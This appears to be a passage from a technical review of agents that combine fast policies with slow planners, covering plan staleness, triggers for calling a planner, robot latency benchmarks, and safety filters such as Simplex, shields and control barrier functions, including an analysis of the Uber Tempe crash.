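The probing, steering and transplant experiments here all used open models with at most 20 billion parameters. Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, which companies seldom give to outsiders. For the commercial models of 2026, the evidence here is behavioural: STOCKTAKE's orders and explanations, and Li and colleagues' comparison of judgements with tool calls. A larger model may get its first answer right more often and so depend less on its reasoning for easy decisions. It may also detect more often that inserted reasoning doesn't fit the situation. The experiments on small models can't show whether either is true.

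Mendi and Bent tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, with and without an instruction to reason. The instruction hardly changed GPT-4o, which missed nearly every moment when it should have spoken. With the instruction, GPT-5.1 spoke at 73% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, up from 47% without it. Reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B, which spoke much less often with it. These results show that reasoning can change a larger model's decisions, but not whether those decisions follow the conclusions of its reasoning.

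## Agents that must act while the planner is still thinking

In the bandit, grid and tool-use tests of language-model agents, nothing changed until the model had finished reasoning, but traffic and conveyor belts keep moving while an agent reasons. An agent that reasons for ten seconds beside a moving belt will do something in the meantime, even if it only stands still, and its plan will describe a scene that is ten seconds old. The slow process can reach the right decision too late, as in the race between going and stopping a movement.

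### Three schedules

A designer can run the planner at a fixed rate, run it continuously alongside the policy, or start it only when something triggers it. According to *System Switch* (Bailo, 2026), robot policies such as GR00T N1 use a fixed rate, earlier real-time game agents plan continuously, and turn-based agents often start planning after events such as repeated failures.

The planner's schedule determines how old a plan is while the policy uses it. If the planner takes L seconds to turn an observation into a plan and starts a new one every T seconds, the policy uses each plan until the next arrives, so the plan's age runs from L to L + T. A planner that takes 2 seconds and starts every 10 leaves the policy with plans between 2 and 12 seconds old. If the same planner runs continuously, restarting as soon as it finishes, T equals L and the plans are between 2 and 4 seconds old. A triggered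 planner uses no compute while the policy acts alone, but its plan still arrives L seconds after the trigger, and never arrives if the trigger fails.

An old plan doesn't hurt performance if it still applies. OpenHelix did as well calling its slow model once per task as calling it constantly, because the instruction stayed the same throughout the task.

### Reading unfinished reasoning

Whatever the schedule, the age can fall below L only if the policy can use a plan before it is complete. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built AgileThinker, an agent that does this, and tested it in three games that continue while the agent reasons. In *Freeway*, the agent crosses lanes of traffic, and a collision sends it back to the start. In *Snake*, it eats apples that soon disappear, and dies if it runs into an obstacle or its own body. In *Overcooked*,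 it makes soup with a scripted partner. If the agent has no move ready when the game advances, it keeps going in the same direction in *Freeway* and *Snake* and stands idle in *Overcooked*.

The researchers measured time in tokens so that the results would not depend on hardware. Each game advanced one step every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens, depending on the setting. At the speed of DeepSeek's own service, even the 4,000-token setting allows about three minutes per move, so these games are slow by human standards. They test how an agent copes when the game changes before it can finish thinking.

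A reactive agent used DeepSeek V3 to choose a move at every step. A planning agent used DeepSeek R1, which reasoned for as many steps as it needed and then issued a series of moves. AgileThinker ran two models at once. Its planning thread reasoned at length about a snapshot of the game. Its reactive thread started near the end of each step, read the latest state and whatever the planning thread had written so far, and chose the move.

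Scores run from 0 to 1. With 8,000 tokens per step, the reactive agent fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, and AgileThinker fell from 0.88 to 0.50. On games of medium difficulty, the planning agent fell from 0.92 at the slowest setting to 0.05 at the fastest, and AgileThinker from 0.90 to 0.58. Wen and colleagues then ran the games by the clock, with six minutes per step:

| Agent | *Freeway* | *Snake* | *Overcooked* |
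|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive only | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

One *Snake* game shows how AgileThinker combines reaction and planning. The reactive agent went for the nearest apple and trapped itself three steps later. The planning agent worked out that this apple led to a collision, but it was still reasoning about an old position when it had to move. AgileThinker's reactive thread read the planning thread's warning in time and headed for a safer apple.

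AgileThinker without its planning thread is roughly the reactive agent. AgileThinker scored 0.50 on hard games and the reactive agent scored 0.15, which is good evidence that the planner influences play at run time. AgileThinker also used more computation, but extra reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. When R1 had to act at every step, with its reasoning cut off at the deadline, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3, mostly because it had not yet produced a move. The researchers didn't test AgileThinker with reasoning from a different game, which would have shown more directly whether the content of the reasoning mattered.

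The reactive thread also needs enough time to use what it reads. With 8,000 tokens per step, it did best when given about 5,000 of them in *Freeway* and 2,000 in the other two games. A smaller allowance could cut it off before it had chosen a move, while a larger one made it start earlier, when the planning thread had written less.

### When the policy decides to ask for help

Continuous planning is wasteful if the policy can handle most decisions alone. The simplest alternative is to call the planner only when the policy's confidence is low. Bailo cites ReDAct, a 2026 system by Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues in which a small language model acts and passes a decision to a large one when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Passing on about 15% of decisions was enough to match the large model's performance on ALFWorld and MiniGrid, two sets of simulated tasks in which the simulation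 advances only when the agent acts.

This trigger can't catch an error that the policy makes confidently. Suppose a policy gets 30 of 100 decisions wrong and sends the planner the 15 it is least sure of, 12 of which are errors. Even a perfect planner would fix only those 12, leaving the other 18 errors uncorrected.

Bailo measured how well a fast model's confidence works as a trigger for calling a slower model in the shooting game *Doom*. Every half second of game time, a small, fast model chooses a command, such as attacking an enemy, opening a door or heading for the exit. He compared several of these models with a rule-based program on 600 recorded decisions, then passed each model's least confident 30% to Qwen3.6-35B, which reasoned before answering. On its own, Qwen3.6-35B agreed with the program 69% of the time. The second column gives the chance that a right answer had higher confidence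 than a wrong one.

| Fast model | Confidence separates right from wrong | Agreement alone | Agreement with 30% passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya (base version) | 0.89 | 56% | 75% |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 60% | 62% |
| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 59% | 60% |

The three were about equally accurate alone, but only Laya gained much from the planner. For the other two, sending the planner their least confident decisions worked no better than sending it random ones.

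Even Laya's confidence was a crude signal. It was high in fights and at doors, where Laya usually chose well, and low when the right choice was to leave or to collect an item. Within any one kind of situation, it separated right from wrong answers no better than chance. The planner therefore received the kinds of decision Laya was bad at, but not Laya's confident mistakes in fights. Choosing which decisions to pass to the planner by confidence gained 15 percentage points over choosing them at random, but the gain fell to 7 when Bailo shuffled the options.

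### Thinking while the game runs

In live play, the reasoner was too slow to answer 30% of the decisions, so Bailo let one plan guide many decisions. A gate called the reasoner when the policy had been unsure three times in a row, or when the player seemed to be making no progress: standing still, failing to carry out commands, repeating one command or reaching no new part of the map. The progress triggers don't depend on the policy's confidence, so they can catch a policy confidently doing the wrong thing, but only after it has wasted several seconds.

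Bailo also replaced the reasoning with a fixed command to explore, and kept the same gate. The results for Laya are averages of three games each:

| What the gate triggered | Map squares visited | Doors opened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Laya alone) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 66 | 8.7 | 0.7 |
| A command to explore | 81 | 9.0 | 3.7 |

On its own, Laya never left its starting square. It moved when given the reasoner's plans, but it also moved when given a command that required no reasoning. The player didn't reach the exit in any game. The reasoner's plans may have kept the player alive longer. Deaths differed in the same direction with another version of Laya, but there were so few games that this could be chance.

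When plans could last long enough to matter, they typically started from a picture 9 to 29 seconds old, depending on the set-up. Plans also failed for reasons unrelated to delay. In three of the set-ups, closed doors stopped 25 plans. The reasoner chose to open the door in one of those cases and concluded that it needed a key in 17. Bailo had told it that some doors need keys, and the game's description didn't show which doors were locked.

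An earlier pilot gave the reasoner's thoughts to a trained policy as advice instead of letting them override the policy's commands, but the policy did not use the advice.

### Triggers outside the policy

SOFAI, an architecture for combining fast and slow solvers, leaves the decision to a separate arbiter. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, tested it on grids where an agent had to find a hidden goal and lost points for every move and every broken constraint. A fast solver proposes each move from past experience. The arbiter then computes

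trust = min(the solver's confidence, the share of its past moves that broke no constraint).

A fast solver that reports 95% confidence but has broken constraints on 40% of its moves gets a trust score of only 0.6. The arbiter checks whether to call the slow solver if trust is no higher than a preset level of risk aversion, or if the current route is going worse than usual. It calls the slow solver only if there is enough time and the expected improvement is large enough to justify using it.

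With a fairly good fast solver, SOFAI scored an average of −122 per route, compared with −453 for the fast solver alone and −208 for the slow one. It took 70 milliseconds, while the slow solver took 236. With a fast solver that moved at random, SOFAI still scored −213, compared with −3,245 for the random solver alone.

The arbiter can therefore discount a policy that is overconfident in general, but it is less useful against a rare, confident error. If a solver breaks constraints on only 3% of its moves, nearly all at one kind of crossing, a confidence of 95% there still gives a trust of 0.95. The arbiter may respond only after the route has gone badly. SOFAI also re-solves some past routes with the slow solver and uses that solver more readily if the new routes are better, but this changes one overall setting, not the trust at that crossing.

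Checking the proposed action directly would catch the error however confident the policy was. In *Dual Process Motion Planning*, Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026) simulate the fast planner's route and call a slow planner if the route hits an obstacle or misses the goal. The check works as long as the map and the simulation are accurate. If the slow planner finds no route in time, the system uses the fast planner's best route, even though that route failed the check.

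Unfamiliarity is another possible trigger. Goh, Yang and Luan (2026), in *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, applied it to TD-MPC2, a program that plans movements by trying out hundreds of action sequences in a learned model. They trained a small policy to imitate the planner and recorded the internal states it visited. For each new state z, their system, Fast-TD-MPC, computes

g(z) = (z − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m),

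where m is the average recorded state and Σ describes how the recorded states vary. For a single quantity, g is the squared distance from the average in standard deviations. If a joint usually moves at a speed of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a speed of 4 gives g = 16. The planner runs when g exceeds a threshold. A call to it takes about 26 milliseconds, against 0.4 for the policy and 0.2 for the detector.

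The table compares this trigger, at one of its stricter thresholds, with a planner that ran every fifth step. The times are averages per step.

| Simulated tasks | Policy alone | Planner at every step | Planner in unfamiliar states | Planner every fifth step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl (score) | 623, 1.6 ms | 820, 27 ms | 785, 6.5 ms | 743, 6.6 ms |
| Meta-World (success) | 87%, 2.5 ms | 84%, 27 ms | 85%, 12 ms | 85%, 7.3 ms |
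| MyoSuite (success) | 35%, 3.6 ms | 40%, 36 ms | 37%, 23 ms | 40%, 9.8 ms |
| ManiSkill2 (success) | 19%, 11 ms | 65%, 46 ms | 32%, 16 ms | 38%, 18 ms |

The trigger had a clear advantage only on DMControl, a collection of movement tasks. On Meta-World, the policy needed no planner. On MyoSuite, the trigger called the planner on about 60% of steps and did no better than a fixed schedule that called it on one step in five. The ManiSkill2 figures are too uncertain to show which schedule did better.

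However, a fixed schedule can't respond to disturbances. When Goh and colleagues added pushes, noise and altered gravity to DMControl, the trigger raised the planner's share of steps from 18% to 45%. The system scored 586, compared with 616 for constant planning and 405 for the policy alone.

Checking for unfamiliar states also misses some errors, because the standard detector treats every state the policy visited during fitting as familiar. If the policy often got into the same trouble during fitting, the detector won't flag it. Goh and colleagues tried a version that counts a state as familiar only if the policy earned at least as much reward there as the planner typically did at the same point. On MyoSuite, one setting of this version succeeded slightly more often than the standard detector in the table (39% against 37%) and took less time (16 ms against 23 ms).

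### Interrupting a skill

A trigger has little effect if the agent must finish what it is doing before it can respond. Sun, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate*, trained a small network to choose between a large robot policy and a fast one. The network chooses only after the robot finishes its current sequence of movements. This helps keep the motion smooth, but if a cup slips early in a sequence, the robot completes the remaining movements before the network can switch policies. The network also reads only the robot's own state, not the camera images, so it may not detect the slip even then.

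Sutton, Precup and Singh showed in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999) when it is safe to interrupt. They considered an agent that picks a skill, such as walking to a doorway, follows it to its end and then picks another. Let Q(s, o) be the expected return from continuing skill o in state s, and V(s) the expected return from stopping there and choosing again. If the agent stops whenever

Q(s, o) < V(s),

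its expected return can't fall from any starting state, and it rises wherever such an interruption may occur. For an agent that always picks the most valuable skill, the rule amounts to switching whenever another skill has a higher value.

The proof starts with a single interruption. The agent behaves as before until that point, and afterwards its expected return is V(s) instead of the smaller Q(s, o). The same argument applies at each later opportunity to interrupt, so a later interruption can't undo the gain.

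The theorem assumes that the values are correct for the current state, but a slow planner may supply values for an earlier one. For example, a hospital robot will reach a ward in 40 seconds by its current corridor, and its planner finds that the lift is free and would take 25 seconds. Switching saves 15 seconds if the lift is still free, but adds 20 seconds if a queue has formed since the planner checked and the lift now takes 60.

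Let p be the probability that the lift is still free. The expected time by lift is

25p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 35p,

which is less than 40 only if p is above 57%. If the probability falls with the plan's age t as e^(−t/30), it drops below 57% after about 17 seconds. The robot should then ignore a plan it should have followed ten seconds earlier. If it used 60 − 35p as the lift's value instead of the planner's 25 seconds, its values would be right given what it knows, and the rule would again be safe on average. To do this, it has to know the plan's age and how quickly lifts fill up.

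### Which robot tasks suffer from delay

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALAGBENCH*, measured how delay affects a robot's success by adding up to 250 milliseconds to the time VLAs took to produce each sequence of movements. The simulated robot had to drop a package into a moving basket, set a bowl on a moving plate, lift a bowl off a moving cabinet, or open a drawer in a moving cabinet. When the targets were almost stationary, a delay of 200 milliseconds changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points. When they moved at 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut its success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% at setting the bowl on the plate, but only from 86.5% to 74.0% at lifting the bowl off the cabinet.

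Delay makes the robot act on an old picture and, if it waits for each new sequence, stop repeatedly. In 200 milliseconds, the plate moves 2 centimetres, two-thirds of the error the set-down task allows. Old pictures matter less for the basket because its opening is 12 centimetres wide, but the pauses slowed the arm's approach by 34% and the arm fell behind the basket.

The researchers express both effects as an increase in the target's speed. With a delay, a target is about as hard to handle as one moving λ times as fast without a delay, where

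λ = 1 + a × (relative increase in the picture's age) + b × (waiting steps per movement step).

They estimated a and b separately for each task. With a 200-millisecond delay, the picture's average age rises from 2 control steps to 6, a relative increase of 2. A robot that stops to wait spends 4 steps waiting for every 5 it moves, a ratio of 0.8. Putting π0.5's estimates into the formula gives these values of λ:

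| Task | Robot stops to wait | Robot keeps moving |
|---|---|---|
| Drop into basket | 1.55 | 1.08 |
| Set down on plate | 1.92 | 1.66 |
| Lift from cabinet | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| Open drawer | 2.07 | 0.94 |

If the robot stops while it computes its next sequence of movements, the drawer task becomes about as hard as if the drawer were moving twice as fast. The penalty disappears if the robot continues its previous sequence while it computes. This helps much less with the plate, because the robot is still planning from an equally old picture. Precise tasks need fresher pictures, and with a delay of only 50 milliseconds the robot could get them by updating its movements at every control step. At 200 milliseconds, neither of the schedules that kept the robot moving restored its success consistently on the two bowl tasks.

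The benefit of keeping the robot moving also depends on the policy. Success on the basket task rose from 48.5% to 81.5% for π0.5, but only from 30% to 32% for GR00T N1.7, which already struggled when the basket started in an unusual place.

Some VLAs take much longer than these delays to write out their reasoning. In Lu and colleagues' LIBERO test, writing the text added about 350 milliseconds to each decision. A plate moving at 10 centimetres per second would travel 3.5 centimetres in that time, more than the set-down task's margin for error. A controller that waited for the text could therefore miss the plate even if the plan was correct. If it kept steering by its own camera instead, it could still use the late plan for information that remained valid, such as which plate to aim for.

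## Safety filters that replace a policy's action

A safety filter has to check every action before it takes effect, often many times a second. A robot can still use a late plan to choose which plate to aim for, but a veto is useless once the action has taken effect. To make the filter fast enough, engineers have it check only whether an action is safe, not whether it is the best one. They also do much of the slow reasoning before the machine starts to move.

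According to Crenshaw (2008), the computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential version of this idea, the *Simplex architecture*, in 2001. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time. It performs well, but nobody can fully verify it. Switching logic hands control to a simpler, verified controller just before the machine enters a state from which that controller could no longer keep it safe. Engineers only have to make sure that the simple controller could still recover after each of the complex controller's commands, without having to prove that the commands themselves are good.

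In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) find the same structure in safety filters from many branches of engineering. A monitor judges the proposed action, and a backup policy provides a safe alternative. A rule determines when and how far to replace the proposed action, so the filter can redirect the policy as well as veto its actions.

### Room to brake

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v, the road ahead is clear for a distance d, and the backup is to brake with deceleration b. If the filter's latency is τ, the car covers vτ before the brakes act. Braking then takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2b). The backup works only if

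d ≥ vτ + v²/(2b).

Braking from 20 metres per second (72 km/h) at 7 m/s² takes 28.6 metres. A delay of 0.1 seconds before braking raises the total stopping distance to about 31 metres, and a one-second delay raises it to about 49.

The filter must also ensure that the backup will still work at the next check. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and has a latency of 0.1 seconds. With 33 metres of clear road, it can let the car continue at 20 m/s, because 31 metres will remain at the next check. With 32 metres, the filter must make the car brake now, although the condition still holds, because only 30 metres would remain at the next check.

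People in the stop-signal task often failed to stop because the signal came too late, but engineers can limit a car's speed so that the filter always has time to stop it. This limit slows the car even when nothing goes wrong. With 31 metres of clear road, a car whose filter takes one second can travel at only about 15 m/s, a quarter slower than one whose filter takes 0.1 seconds.

### States with no safe backup

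A car travelling at 20 m/s with 25 metres of clear road hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time by braking at 7 m/s². Hsu and colleagues distinguish states where failure hasn't happened yet from *safe* states, in which some backup can prevent failure at all future times. A filter that intervenes only when a state looks like a failure will act too late.

For more complicated machines, engineers can find the safe states by working backwards from the failures. Let g(x) be a safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for failures. Let f(x, a, w) be the next state after action a and a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind. The value of a state is then

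V(x) = min{ g(x), maxₐ min_w V(f(x, a, w)) }.

V(x) is the smallest safety margin the machine will have, starting from state x, if it always takes the safest action and always meets the worst disturbance. If V(x) is negative, no backup is guaranteed to work. The filter allows a proposed action if the next state's value will be at least zero whatever the disturbance, and otherwise takes the safest action. No filter could allow more actions and keep the same guarantee.

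The calculation quickly becomes too large as variables are added. With 100 possible values for each variable, a table of V needs 10,000 entries for two variables and a trillion for six. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous variables, but an arm with seven joints has 14, a position and a speed for each joint. Engineers therefore often use a smaller set of states that they can show to be safe, or test the backup while the machine runs.

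At each step, *model predictive shielding* simulates the proposed action followed by a backup policy. It allows the action if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. Otherwise it uses the backup, which it already tested at an earlier step. If the backup works at the start and the simulation is accurate, the machine will always have a backup that works.

A filter that classifies too many safe states as unsafe makes the machine overly cautious. Hsu and colleagues mention robots that froze among pedestrians, and prototype driverless cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

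Switching completely between policy and backup can also make a machine jerk back and forth near the edge of the safe set. A *control barrier function* avoids this by limiting how fast the machine may approach the edge. For a robot that sets its own speed and is h metres from a wall, the limit could be

speed towards the wall ≤ 0.5h.

The robot may then approach at 2 m/s from four metres away and at 0.5 m/s from one metre away. The filter leaves slower commands unchanged and reduces faster ones to the limit, so it changes the policy's action as little as the rule allows.

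### Planning the veto in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied this approach to policies that are still learning. A program builds the filter, called a *shield*, from a precisely stated rule and a rough model of the environment. It treats the problem as a game between the shield and the environment, and finds every state from which the shield can prevent a violation of the rule, whatever the environment does.

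In one example, a policy opens and closes the inlet valve of a hot-water tank. The tank must never run dry or reach 100 litres, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. One to two litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to one litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. If the policy opens the valve at 94 litres, the level could reach 100 before the valve is allowed to close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

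The game for this tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. While the tank is running, the shield only looks up which actions are allowed in the current state. The planner finishes before the policy proposes an action, so planning time adds nothing to the latency.

In another experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. With a shield it never crashed, while a car without one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, a shield enforced two rules about when to surface, and the policy's performance did not change.

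### What a guarantee assumes

The shield's guarantee for the tank depends on its model of the flow. If a faulty pump delivered three litres a second, the shield would still allow the valve to open at 93 litres, and the level could reach 102 three seconds later.

A braking filter has the same weakness. Suppose it assumes a deceleration of 7 m/s², but the road is wet and the car can reach only 4 m/s². If the filter starts to brake at the last moment it considers safe, the car will reach the obstacle at about 13 m/s, even though the filter's calculations were correct.

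Hsu and colleagues point out that safety guarantees apply only under stated conditions, such as certain roads, weather and behaviour by others. This is their answer to the complaint that such guarantees promise the impossible. The choice of conditions also affects how useful the machine is. A car that allows for every pedestrian on the pavement stepping out at any moment will crawl through town. It can drive faster if it assumes nobody will step out, but then the guarantee doesn't apply when somebody does.

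The filter also needs a margin for sensing errors. If the sensors can overestimate the clear distance by three metres, the filter must add three metres to the distance it requires. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, adds that a filter needs recent estimates of the machine's state, a feasible alternative action, and a fallback in case its calculation fails. It also needs rules for returning control to the policy without switching back and forth too often.

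Some filters guarantee safety only with a certain probability, and it matters whether that probability applies to a single step or the whole task. If each step is safe with a probability of 99.9%, the filter acts 20 times a second, and failures are independent, the machine has only a 30% chance of getting through a minute without a failure. Filters that use a neural network to estimate V can handle more complicated machines, but Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimates alone come with no guarantee.

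### When a veto blocks a needed reflex

A filter that brakes hard for obstacles that aren't there can cause crashes. To avoid false alarms, Uber's engineers programmed the car in the Tempe crash to suppress emergency braking for one second. According to the NTSB, this delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required deceleration that exceeded 7 m/s² or built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began.

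When the delay began, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from the woman. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 9 m/s² on that road, which gives a stopping distance of just under 21 metres. Full braking might therefore have stopped the car in time, but only if it had begun within about a tenth of a second.

Removing the delay alone would not have stopped the car in time, because Uber had also limited braking to 7 m/s², and at that rate the car needed about 27 metres to stop. Braking could also build up at no more than 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² from zero would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. Earlier braking would still have reduced the impact speed.

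Slowing down can also prevent a collision without stopping the car, because it gives a pedestrian time to get out of the way. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system with 20 variations of the woman's walk. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 of the 20 cases, this gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour (4.5 m/s). The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

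Uber had switched off Volvo's system partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module had no rule for which commands to follow if both systems sent them. After the crash, engineers moved Uber's radars to another frequency and set priorities for braking commands. A design that adds a second filter therefore needs a rule for which filter takes priority.

Uber also phased out the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour (11 m/s), a speed from which a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about nine metres. The lack of extra false alarms therefore doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary at Uber's earlier, higher speeds.

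### Choosing among the policy's proposals

Some planners can only choose among actions the policy proposes. This gives them less power than a filter with its own backup. If a policy proposes an acceptable action 2% of the time, the chance that 16 independent samples include at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%.

Even a perfect selector would fail the other 72% of the time. Raising its chance of success to 95% would take about 150 samples, or more if the policy's samples tend to be similar. MuZero's search has a related problem with moves that the policy gives a low prior.

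An imperfect selector does even worse. Suppose it accepts every acceptable action but also 5% of the unacceptable ones. A batch of 16 contains on average 0.32 acceptable actions and 15.68 unacceptable ones. The selector accepts an average of 0.78 unacceptable actions per batch, so about 70% of the actions it accepts are unacceptable. Drawing more samples makes an acceptable action more likely to be available, but doesn't lower that percentage.

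In Alshiekh and colleagues' method, the policy ranks several actions and a shield picks the highest-ranked safe one, or substitutes its own action if none is safe. They tested it in a grid where a robot had to visit two areas while avoiding a moving opponent. The robot found the best route only when it ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe proposals. When it proposed only one action at a time, it settled on a worse route.

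The longer list leaves more of the choice to the policy, because the shield can often use the policy's second or third preference. It also lets the policy learn from several actions in one step, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Filters on learned robot policies

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter on VLAs, including π0.5, in simulated handling tasks. The filter used an exact simulator to predict the consequences of each action. It raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across eight combinations of policy and benchmark.

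In one set of 200 paired episodes, the filter raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0%. It made 50 unsafe episodes safe and three safe ones unsafe. In a harder set of 500, the share rose only from 40.4% to 63.4%, even though the filter's simulator was exact. A real robot would have to estimate where objects are and how they will move.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested filters that worked from images and a rule stated in words. Some filters were each trained for a single rule, while one general filter handled all the rules. The table gives results for one collision-avoidance task and two tasks in which the robot had to do things in the right order.

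| Task | Filter | Success | Rule | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions | Single-rule | 54% | Collisions in 56% | 19% |
| Avoid collisions | General | 40% | Collisions in 46% | 18% |
| Correct order, task A | Single-rule | 34% | Correct in 74% | 40% |
| Correct order, task A | General | 52% | Correct in 80% | 32% |
| Correct order, task B | Single-rule | 2% | Correct in 50% | 72% |
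| Correct order, task B | General | 0% | Correct in 64% | 69% |

The filters reduced collisions compared with the policy alone, but collisions remained common. With the single-rule filter, the success and collision rates add up to 110%, so at least 10% of episodes included both a success and a collision. In task B, the filters intervened about 70% of the time and the robot almost never succeeded. The task may have been too hard for the policy anyway, but a filter that intervenes this often controls much of the robot's behavior, and it is designed to enforce the rule rather than finish the task.

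Interventions can also make the policy itself perform worse. If a filter pushes an arm sideways to avoid a cup, the arm may end up in a position that never occurred in the policy's training, and the policy may then choose a bad action. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) trains the policy on more varied demonstrations to better prepare it for the positions a filter leaves the arm in.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, changed the filter instead. They worked with diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into movements, as GR00T's action expert does. Their filter brakes the arm without taking it off the path the policy chose, so the arm stays in familiar positions. In simulation and in real tasks alongside people, it preserved the policy's success rate and outperformed filters such as control barrier functions by up to 68% in task success.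 It works best when waiting is enough to make the path safe. If a box blocks the path permanently, braking prevents the collision, but the arm can't reach its goal.

A filter for a handling robot must also identify the object the robot is supposed to touch, or it will treat that object as an obstacle and prevent the grasp. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) identifies the target from the VLA's attention at every step and removes it from the list of obstacles. This adds little computation because the VLA has already computed its attention. But if the policy attends to the wrong object, the filter may stop protecting that object just as the arm reaches for it.

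### Taking the filter away

A filter used during training can leave the policy unable to act safely alone. In one of two training methods that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, when the shield replaces the policy's action, the policy's original proposal receives the reward that the replacement earned. In the tank example, the policy might propose opening the valve at 95 litres. The shield keeps the valve closed, the tank doesn't overflow, and the policy learns that proposing to open the valve works well. Without the shield, the same proposal could make the tank overflow.

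The other way is to penalise the unsafe proposal. This teaches the policy to avoid it, but the trained policy may still propose some unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

A policy can also learn from the actions a safety filter substitutes, as MuZero's policy learns from its search. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) mentions this option for learning methods that store past experience. The filter acts as an expert, and its safe actions replace the unsafe ones in the stored data. The paper also warns that policies trained with a filter may depend on it and perform poorly without it, though the paper's own method assumes the filter stays in use.

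If the filter remains in place, the policy's dependence on it need not reduce performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a filter, with no information about the filter, can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety rules. The proof doesn't establish that the policy will learn equally fast.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) deliberately trains robot policies to depend on a safety filter. The filter looks for the safe action closest to the one the policy proposes, and uses a backup policy if it finds none. Because training includes the results of these interventions, the policies learn to avoid needless overrides. The robots keep the same filter after training. Replacing it with a stricter one could bring back the overrides that the policies had learned to avoid, while a more permissive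 one could let through actions that the old filter always corrected.
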